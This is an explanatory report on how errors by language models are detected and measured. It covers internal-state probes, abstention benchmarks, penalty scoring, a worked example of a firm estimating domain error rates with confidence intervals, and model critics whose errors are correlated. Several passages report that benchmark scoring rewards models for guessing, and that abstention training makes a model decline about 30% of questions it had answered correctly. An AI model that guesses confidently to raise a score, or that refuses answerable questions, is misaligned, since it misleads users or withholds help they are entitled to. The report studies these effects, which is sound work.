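A model's internal calculations might contain signs of error that don't appear in its answers. Researchers look for these signs by recording the numbers a model computes while answering many questions, then training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Several earlier studies had some success with this, which led to the idea that models "know" when they are making things up.

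Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes instead detect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject. If a model has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston, an answer that she was born in Portland is a guess. Answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, is a different kind of error, because the training data contains a great deal about Obama and his name often appears there near "Chicago".

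The researchers gave two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, about 12,000 statements to complete. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they treated the error as based on a learned association with the subject. Otherwise, they treated it as a guess unconnected with the subject, like the one about Brenda Johnston. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors based on associations and 7,381 guesses.

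Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Guesses | Errors based on associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's state just before it answers | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All three signals identified wrong guesses well. On errors based on associations, the probe was mediocre and the other two signals were no better than chance. The model's internal states are similar when it recalls a false association and when it recalls a fact.

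Some of this similarity could come from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they defined the second kind by its heavy use of information about the subject, which correct answers also use. But they found the same similarity in parts of the model they hadn't used for sorting. Page views, which are external to the model, didn't separate those errors from correct answers either.

Page views also identified guesses about as well as the answer's probability did. A model's confidence may therefore largely reflect how obscure the subject is, which the user can often judge without help. Confidence is least informative for well-known subjects, where people are least likely to check. For the least-viewed subjects, only 1% of LLaMA's answers were errors based on associations and 94% were guesses. For the most-viewed subjects, 14% were errors based on associations and 34% were guesses, so associations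 accounted for nearly three in ten errors.

Cheang and colleagues found that low probability identified most guesses about obscure subjects, but Huang and colleagues found that chat models often assigned very high probability to false answers about fairly obscure ones. Differences in the models' later training might explain this partial disagreement, but neither study establishes that. Both studies also exclude models that reason at length before answering, which may detect errors that these small models miss.

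### Models that know more don't always abstain more

Users of commercial chatbots can't see these internal signals, but they can see whether a model declines to answer. AA-Omniscience measures how well models judge when to decline. On its results page from the start of November 2026, models ranked very differently for knowledge than for caution.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong (68 − 46). It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it got wrong, was about 69% (22 ÷ 32). Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

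Leaving aside partly correct answers, Fable was wrong about 24% of the time when it attempted a question, and Gemini about 7%. Per hundred questions, Fable gave about nine more correct answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable would therefore score better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a correct one. That weighting might suit a quiz team with time to check the answers, but it would hardly suit a pharmacist.

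A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. On the original version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate listed on Jackson and colleagues' results page, 1%. Its name indicates that it has about a billion parameters, and Gemma 3 at that size lacked most of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. A small model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if that is most of the test.

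Developers can change a model's caution quickly, so a company's reputation for caution is a poor guide to its next model. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Anthropic led because its models were cautious, while Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. A year later, Google had the cautious model, with a rate of 11%, and Anthropic had the one that answered the most questions correctly. The questions had changed, but not enough to explain the drop in Google's rate.

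The accuracy ranking has changed again. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues blame the lack of caution partly on how people score models. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong. Developers want high scores, so they tend to train and select models that guess.

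OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how judging models by accuracy alone encourages guessing, since o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than the far more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't solve the problem while most prominent tests still reward guessing.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The break-even rule for a penalty of *L* points, *L*/(1 + *L*), then sets the confidence a model needs before it should answer:

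| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 1 | above 50% |
| 3 | above 75% |
| 9 | above 90% |
| 19 | above 95% |

Test-makers have begun to include such penalties, which can sometimes lower a model's score for attempting more questions even when it gets most of them right. In the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination", which presumably means 100% minus the hallucination rate. The model in the earlier example gave 600 correct, 40 partly correct and 200 wrong answers, and abstained 160 times. If it attempted ten of the questions it had declined and got seven right, its accuracy would rise by 0.7 points and its hallucination rate by about 1.7. After weighting, it would gain 0.07 points for accuracy and lose 0.08 for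 hallucination.

Answering improves this model's expected score on the index only when its confidence is above about 77%. For a model with 20% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, the threshold is about 48%. The thresholds differ because the fewer questions a model fails to answer correctly, the more each extra wrong answer raises its hallucination rate. The index therefore sets a higher threshold for more accurate models, whereas a fixed penalty would set the same threshold for all of them.

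A penalty also works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' study, the chat version of Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 correct and 1,768 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. If it had followed the rule for a 19-point penalty and given only those answers, it would have scored 5,140 − 19 × 1,768, or about −28,000. The base version would have scored +935. Telling such a chat model about the penalty would not be enough, though training it with penalties might improve its calibration.

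Huang and colleagues' results also suggest a cause of confident errors besides accuracy tests. Standard preference training rewards a model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred one. Changing only the tests might leave many of these errors in place.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it would have answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions it had guessed on and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those it would have guessed on, but only 28% of those it had got wrong because of a familiar association. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

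## How do you measure the error rate in one domain?

Neither users nor models can reliably tell which answers are wrong, so an organisation that wants to know a model's error rate in its own field has to test the model on its own questions. Most of the work is writing the correct answers, and the easiest mistake is reading too much into a small sample. A model that gets one of 20 test questions wrong has a measured error rate of 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be 1% or 23%.

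Suppose a firm that advises small businesses wants separate error rates for tax, employment and contract questions. Half of its enquiries are about tax, 20% about employment and 30% about contracts.

### Fix the product and its settings

The firm first decides exactly what it is testing. A chatbot consists of a model, the provider's instructions to it, a reasoning setting and perhaps a search tool, and changing any of these can change the error rate. In the test by Fan and colleagues, for example, search greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's failures in medicine.

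Web search doesn't always make a model more accurate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without, but GLM 5.3 solved 21 with search and 26 without. The firm should therefore test with the same search setting its staff use.

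The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to record the model version, the settings and the company that runs the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who runs it. It also warns against using the final test questions to adjust the prompt, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The firm could refine its instructions to the chatbot on 30 spare questions, then keep them unchanged for the final test.

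### Draw the questions from real use

The best source of questions is a record of what people have asked. The firm takes a random sample of last year's enquiries, removes the clients' names and leaves the wording unchanged, including any false premises. Lawyers asked to invent questions would probably write tidier and harder ones. The firm also mustn't keep only the questions the model gets wrong, since that can distort comparisons between domains.

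A log of past chatbot conversations is a less reliable source, because staff who distrust the chatbot on employment law will rarely ask it about that subject. If the firm plans to put every enquiry to the chatbot, it should sample from all its enquiries, including those that now go to a specialist.

The firm then sorts the questions by domain and by a second feature that affects the risk of error. Rarity is a good choice. A tax question could count as common if last year's enquiries include at least five about the same rule, and as rare otherwise. The firm has to sort the questions before it sees any answers, or it may be tempted to call a question rare because the model got it wrong.

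Suppose the sample has 150 common tax questions and 50 rare ones, the same proportions as in the firm's enquiries. The model gets 3 of the common questions wrong (2%) and 9 of the rare ones (18%). Its error rate for tax is 12 in 200, or 6%, but a specialist who handles mostly rare questions would see a rate much closer to 18%.

Errors tend to cluster in questions that share facts. GLM 5.3 did worse with search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the rest. A model that misunderstands one client's situation could likewise get five questions about that client wrong. If the firm drew five questions from each of 40 clients, and the correlation between results for the same client was 0.3, the 200 questions would measure the error rate only as precisely as about 91 independent ones, or 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3). Drawing no more than one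 question per client avoids this problem.

### Write the reference answers first

A specialist should write each reference answer before anyone reads the model's answer, because a fluent answer can persuade even an expert to accept it without checking. The reference answer should list the facts that a correct reply must contain, along with the country and date it applies to, because a tax threshold that is correct in March can be out of date by April.

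First-hand knowledge is a particularly good reference for checking claims. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models for a biography of the researcher Martin Monperrus, who checked the claims from memory. Thirteen models made no errors, and Grok 4 made at least nine. One question about one person is too little to rank models, and the longest reply was eight times the length of the shortest, so it had more chances to contain errors. But Monperrus could spot false details that an outsider would struggle to check, such as an invented interest in photography. The nearest equivalent for the firm is an enquiry that a court or tax authority has since settled.

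The firm also decides in advance what counts as wrong and how much each kind of error matters. It might use three levels:

- A minor error leaves the advice sound, such as a wrong section number.
- A serious error would make a client pay the wrong amount.
- A severe error would make a client miss a deadline and lose a claim.

It counts abstentions separately, because a client who gets no answer can still ask a person.

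### Mark without knowing which model answered

Markers who know which product wrote an answer may be lenient with the one they prefer. If the firm is testing several products, it should remove the product names, put the answers in a uniform layout and shuffle them. Two people should mark some of the same answers independently to show how often markers disagree.

A model can do much of the marking, but only after the firm has compared its marks with a person's. Monperrus gave five models a list of known errors and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the errors, and 99% of its reports were correct. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and only 25% of its reports were correct. This was an easy version of the task, since the models already had the list of errors.

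A strong model isn't necessarily the best grader. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers on AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, including GPT-5.

### Ask each question several times

A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the firm could ask each question five times, in separate conversations. Some variation remains even with the model's randomness setting at zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests.

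Suppose 60 of the 1,000 answers to the tax questions are wrong. The model might get the same 12 questions wrong all five times, or it might get 30 questions wrong two times out of five. The error rate is 6% in both cases, but asking a question again would often expose an error in the second case and never in the first.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that a group of models averaged about 83% both on reading simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when asked the same question repeatedly than on the logic task, but their results varied more from question to question.

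NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The firm wants to know the second, because it won't receive the same 200 enquiries next year. Repeating the questions gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on those 200, but the firm can only find out how typical they are by testing new ones.

The firm therefore can't treat 1,000 answers to 200 questions as 1,000 separate results. Doing so would give a 95% interval of 4.7% to 7.6% for the tax error rate. If the same 12 questions fail every time, the correct interval is 3.5% to 10.2%, because the 800 extra answers add no information.

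Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

One solution is to resample whole questions, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For the tax questions, a computer would draw a question at random 200 times from the set of 200, allowing duplicates and keeping all five answers to each. It would calculate the error rate, repeat the process thousands of times and take the middle 95% of these error rates as the interval.

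Asking each question more than once is still worthwhile, especially for comparing models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that chance variation between answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and averaging repeated answers removes much of that variation. The firm has already paid for the reference answers, so asking again costs little.

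### Calculate the range

The usual 95% interval is the measured error rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. It works badly for small samples. One error in 20 questions gives a range of −4.6% to 14.6%, although an error rate can't be negative. No errors in 20 gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to make an error.

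Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the usual formula on 80,000 simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Resampling also gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

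(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 12 errors in 200 questions, the formula gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or 3.5% to 10.2%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) says the Wilson interval works well with as few as three trials.

Contract questions take the firm's specialists longest to answer, so suppose it has reference answers for only 20 of them. Using one answer per question, its results are:

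| Domain | Questions | Wrong | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Employment | 120 | 18 | 15% | 9.7% to 22.5% |
| Contract | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% |

Contract law has the lowest measured error rate, but one more wrong answer would have doubled it to 10%, so the firm has no good evidence that the model is more accurate there than in employment law.

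If the firm repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance differences in which questions the firm drew, not for wrong reference answers or a sample that differs from the firm's real enquiries.

Measuring rare but severe errors requires a large sample. If two of the 12 tax errors are severe, the severe error rate is 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3.6%. If none are, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

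The same formula shows why Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on topic results from AA-Omniscience's public questions. If a model gets 7 of a topic's 14 questions wrong, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 27% to 73%, which covers most of the range between a good model and a terrible one.

The firm can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15%, it needs about 140 questions in each domain. For rates of 6% and 10%, it needs about 720 in each. A small firm can therefore find out which domains have much higher error rates than others, but it will rarely be able to rank domains with similar rates.

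### Steady the small groups

If 140 contract questions would cost too much, the firm can use its tax and employment results to improve the contract estimate. This method, called partial pooling, moves each domain's estimated error rate towards the average, and moves it furthest for the domains with the fewest questions.

A simple version, which *DIAG* (2026) uses to estimate success rates by topic, works as if each domain had *k* extra questions with the average error rate:

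pooled rate = (errors + *k* × average rate) ÷ (questions + *k*)

The firm has 31 errors in 340 questions, an average error rate of 9.1%. If *k* is 40, the estimated error rate for contract questions becomes (1 + 40 × 0.091) ÷ 60 = 7.7%. The estimate for employment questions falls from 15% to 13.5%, and the estimate for tax questions rises from 6% to 6.5%.

The right value of *k* depends on how much the domains' true error rates differ. A value of 40 suits a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and more similar domains call for a larger *k*. Three domains are too few to estimate that spread well, so the firm should try several values. The choice hardly matters here, because the contract rate would be 7.1% with *k* at 20 and 8.3% with *k* at 80.

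Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a more elaborate version on datasets with 40 to more than 200 groups of questions. They combined each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups. On average, their estimates had about 30% lower squared error than estimating each group separately, and the intervals were about 20% narrower. The language models they used are old, but the method should carry over to newer ones.

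The predictions used a description of each group's topic, the model's confidence and which model it was. Leaving out the topic description made little difference, but leaving out the other two made the predictions clearly worse. A model's overall accuracy therefore predicted its accuracy on a new topic better than the topic's name did.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute that extends partial pooling to several levels at once, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within domains. They say it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per group. They also warn that analysing each domain separately leads people to exaggerate one model's advantage over another in a particular domain.

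Pooling can hide a domain whose error rate really is unusual. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), pooling is most likely to make an estimate worse when a group is far from the average or already has precise results. If the model had got 6 of the 20 contract questions wrong, pooling with *k* at 40 would have cut the contract rate from 30% to 17%. If the true rate were 30%, the firm would badly underestimate it. The firm should publish the raw counts next to the pooled rates, and test more questions wherever the two differ a lot.

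### Match the results to the firm's own workload

The firm's raw average error rate of 9.1% applies to its sample, in which only 6% of the questions are about contracts. To estimate the error rate for its real enquiries, the firm weights each domain's error rate by that domain's share of the work: 0.5 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.3 × 7.7% = 8.3%.

The error rate needs a further adjustment for an office of the firm that gets an unusual share of rare questions. If half of the office's tax questions are rare, its measured tax error rate would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%, instead of 6%.

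The weights also show where more testing would help most. Before pooling, contract questions account for about two thirds of the variance in the firm's overall estimate, because they make up 30% of the work but have only 20 test results. Another 50 contract questions would improve the estimate far more than another 50 tax questions.

### Check the reference answers

Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's solutions to their physics problems, several appeared to be wrong. They consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right in all of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

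The questions can also be flawed. After the final runs, an automated check found two problems that didn't fully specify which mathematical conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues changed the marking to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

Other tests probably contain similar mistakes. Chandra and colleagues note that recent research has raised doubts about the marking in some physics benchmarks. Models scored higher on their own problems than on some other collections, even though theirs appeared more advanced on average. Wrong reference answers in those other collections are one possible reason.

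People tend to recheck only the answers marked wrong, which makes the model look better than it is. Suppose the firm rechecks its 12 tax errors and finds that the model was right in three of them. The model's error rate falls from 6% to 4.5%. But some of the 188 answers marked correct may be wrong too, if the specialist and the model both relied on a rule that has since changed. If the firm rechecks 40 of those and finds one wrong, it should expect about five errors among all 188. That would raise the error rate to about 7%, above the original 6%. One error in 40 gives only a rough estimate, but the firm should recheck both kinds of answer because mistakes in either can change the error rate.

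The firm can't recheck everything, so it might start with questions on which several models gave the same answer but the reference answer was different. NIST suggests finding suspicious questions by estimating each one's difficulty from the models' results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty for 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. That could mean models and people find different things hard, or that the writers' labels are wrong.

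### Keep the questions private

A model that has seen the test questions in training may recall the answers without being able to answer similar questions. Suppose 30 of the firm's 200 tax questions had leaked into the training data and the model got all 30 right. Its 12 errors would then all come from the other 170 questions, so its error rate on unseen questions would be 7.1%, compared with 6% across all 200.

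Test-makers guard against this mainly by hiding the questions. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of AA-Omniscience for this reason. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Unpublished questions can still leak. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for problems whose solutions weren't public, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve them, so the researchers couldn't rule out a leak. The firm should check whether its contract lets the chatbot's provider train on what staff type, because running the test sends the provider every question.

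Changing the details of a question can show whether a model is repeating a remembered answer. One of the physics problems was based on a published calculation in five dimensions, but asked for the result in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, using search, applied the published five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer. The firm could do the same by changing an employee's length of service so that a different notice period applies. If the model does much worse on the changed questions than on the originals, the original score is probably too high.

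### Repeat the test when something changes

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the product that was tested. Since an upgrade can improve accuracy much more in some domains than in others, as GPT-5.2 did, the firm should rerun its test whenever the provider announces a new model.

Providers can also change the product without announcing it. The International Network warns that their technical changes can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in overall scores. A monthly test of perhaps 50 questions should catch a serious fault, but it won't detect a rise in the error rate from 6% to 10%.

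The firm should give the old and new versions the same questions, so that neither gets a harder set. Suppose the old version got 12 of the 200 tax questions wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If the new version fails the same 12 and eight others, all eight changes are for the worse, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it instead gets those 12 right and fails 20 others, 12 changes are for the better and 20 for the worse. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so the firm couldn't conclude that the new version is worse.

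Some answers will change even if the product hasn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The firm can do the same by running its test twice on one day. If eight marks change between those two runs, eight changes a month later don't show that the product has changed.

The law changes too, so the firm also has to keep its reference answers up to date.

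## Can errors be found by having an answer criticised?

The firm in the last example can test its chatbot on a few hundred questions, but its staff may use thousands of answers a year that have no reference answer. Some of those can be checked by a critic, a person or model that looks for errors in an answer without seeing a reference answer. The best model critics find 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. They also flag some correct answers as wrong, and they tend to miss the same errors as the models they check. The share of answers a critic flags is therefore not an error rate, but the firm can use it to estimate one if people also mark a sample of the answers.

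### What a critique contains

A useful critique identifies a passage and the error in it, and gives grounds that someone else can check. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. One paper described a dataset of 30 million pairs. The checker cited the page and paragraph and reported that the dataset has only about 0.3 million. A human reviewer checked the figure and agreed. A remark that the data section seemed unreliable would have been much harder to confirm or reject.

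Critiques differ mainly in where the grounds come from:

- In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer looks for errors in it.
- In critique by another model, the second model may know things that the first does not.
- A domain expert draws on training or first-hand knowledge, as Monperrus did when he checked his own biography.
- In source checking, a person or model compares each claim with documents.

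Self-critique is the easiest kind of criticism to arrange. It can sometimes work, since models recognise some answers they can't recall. But McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model gets extra information during the process. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that small chat models removed few of their confident errors when asked to correct themselves.

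### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She heard about the second prize over breakfast."

The checker first splits the paragraph into claims, replacing "she" with the name so that each claim makes sense alone. It then searches for evidence on each one and marks it:

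| Claim | What the search finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize | The other winners were Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 | She won it in 1911 | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie heard about the second prize over breakfast | Nothing either way | Unverifiable |

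The sources support three of the five claims, contradict one, and neither support nor contradict the breakfast story. The share of false claims is therefore 20% if the story is true and 40% if it isn't. A test such as HalluHard, which counts every unsupported claim as a failure, would give a failure rate of 40%.

The rate also depends on how the checker splits the text. If it treats the place and year of birth as one claim, there are four claims and the contradicted share rises to 25%. Padding an answer with easy true statements lowers the rate. Claim checking can't detect omissions, so an answer about credit cards that never mentions interest could get a perfect score.

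Researchers have used this method on long answers since at least 2023, when FActScore split model-written text into small facts and measured the share that a source supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) cites it along with *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a checker called SAFE. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE and its successors. SAFE has a model write search queries for each fact and judge the fact from the results. VeriScore extracts only the claims that a search could settle. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact reads longer pieces of each source and skips some searches when the checking model is already confident about a claim.

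Skipping searches saves time but is risky, because chat models give many false answers with high confidence. A checker that has high confidence in 1910 as the year of the prize would not search for the date.

VeriFastScore's results correlate strongly with VeriScore's, so the faster method can replace the slower one, but the correlation doesn't show that either is accurate. Comparing a method's results with human judgments is a better test of accuracy. The judge in Fan and colleagues' test agreed with the human consensus 88% of the time, which is too low to certify that an individual claim is true.

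### CriticGPT and the price of catching more

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to train a model specifically to criticise. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The researchers could then check other critiques of the same code against those descriptions. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques that the contractors rated highly.

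CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could have done better than the models, but the reviewers were the contractors OpenAI actually used.

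Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for length. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but raised more false alarms. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they deleted some of its comments.

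The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem. Most of the problems it flagged in these answers did not substantially lower the rating.

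A better critic can raise fewer false alarms without missing more errors. When Monperrus tested models as markers, GPT-5.2 found as many of the known errors as Gemini 3 Pro, but 35% of the errors GPT-5.2 reported were false alarms, compared with 1% of Gemini's.

### Critics of scientific papers

Bianchi and colleagues' checker uses one model to list possible mistakes and a second to discard doubtful ones. People examined 316 of the remaining possible mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real. To find out how much the checker missed, the researchers inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

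Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. If 83% of those are real, and the real ones make up 60% of all the mistakes in the papers, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 60 papers also weren't typical, since the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each.

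*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers containing 357 planted errors, which ranged from a typo to a reversed conclusion. The table shows the percentage of these errors that each of five reviewers found. "Claude Code" is Claude Opus 4.7 when it can run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with calculation tools and always reads the cited papers.

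| Reviewer | Astrophysics: citations | Astrophysics: mathematics | Astrophysics: all errors | Machine learning: citations | Machine learning: mathematics | Machine learning: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 45 | 37 | 27 | 62 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 78 | 72 |
| Claude Code | 27 | 71 | 61 | 60 | 71 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 76 | 61 | 58 | 91 | 81 |
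| Skepthical | 47 | 74 | 71 | 53 | 78 | 77 |

All five found 6 to 20 percentage points more of the errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. Part of the gap may come from the errors themselves, because Claude planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini planted the machine learning ones. Still, a critic's catch rate in one field is not a reliable guide to its catch rate in another.

These five reviewers had detailed instructions, 978 lines long for the single models. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced them with a one-sentence request for a referee report, the share of errors Gemini caught in astrophysics fell from 37% to 12%, while GPT-5.5's share hardly changed. Two small models trained on past reviews, OpenReviewer-8B and PaperAudit-Bench's detector, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

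The researchers also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics tool to decide which of those flags were false, so Skepthical's low overall rate of false flags, 3% to 4%, needs independent confirmation.

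### Critics often make the same mistakes

A critic can't correct an error that it shares. In Monperrus's test, Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b all wrongly listed him as a laureate of the European Research Council. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-32B, from different companies, both dated his doctorate to 2007, a year too early. If one of these models had checked, from memory, a biography written by another with the same error, it could easily have approved the mistake.

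Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 mostly older models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so the excess doesn't all come from similar training. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and it was higher between more accurate models even after allowing for company.

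This matters most when a judge has no reference answer and marks answers against its own. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge gets ten of those 20 wrong too. If they choose the same wrong option on six of the ten, the judge will mark those six as correct and catch only 14 of the 20 errors. If the judge also gets five of the other 80 questions wrong, it will mark five correct answers as errors. It will then report 19 errors, close to the true total of 20, although five of the 19 are false. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

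Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula used earlier for questions from the same client, three such judges provide as much information as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote raised accuracy only from 92% to 93%.

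Wrong reference choices could account for some of that correlation. If 4% of the reference choices were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be right about 92% of the time. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because they would all seem to fail on the same faulty pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges made many more errors of their own, so this result is weak evidence about the strong judges.

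Choosing a critic from another company isn't enough to avoid shared errors. Errors had a correlation of about 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 between three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But adding weaker judges to the panel didn't reliably improve its decisions. A mixed panel of 11 was less accurate than the three leading models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

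### What search, calculation and proof add

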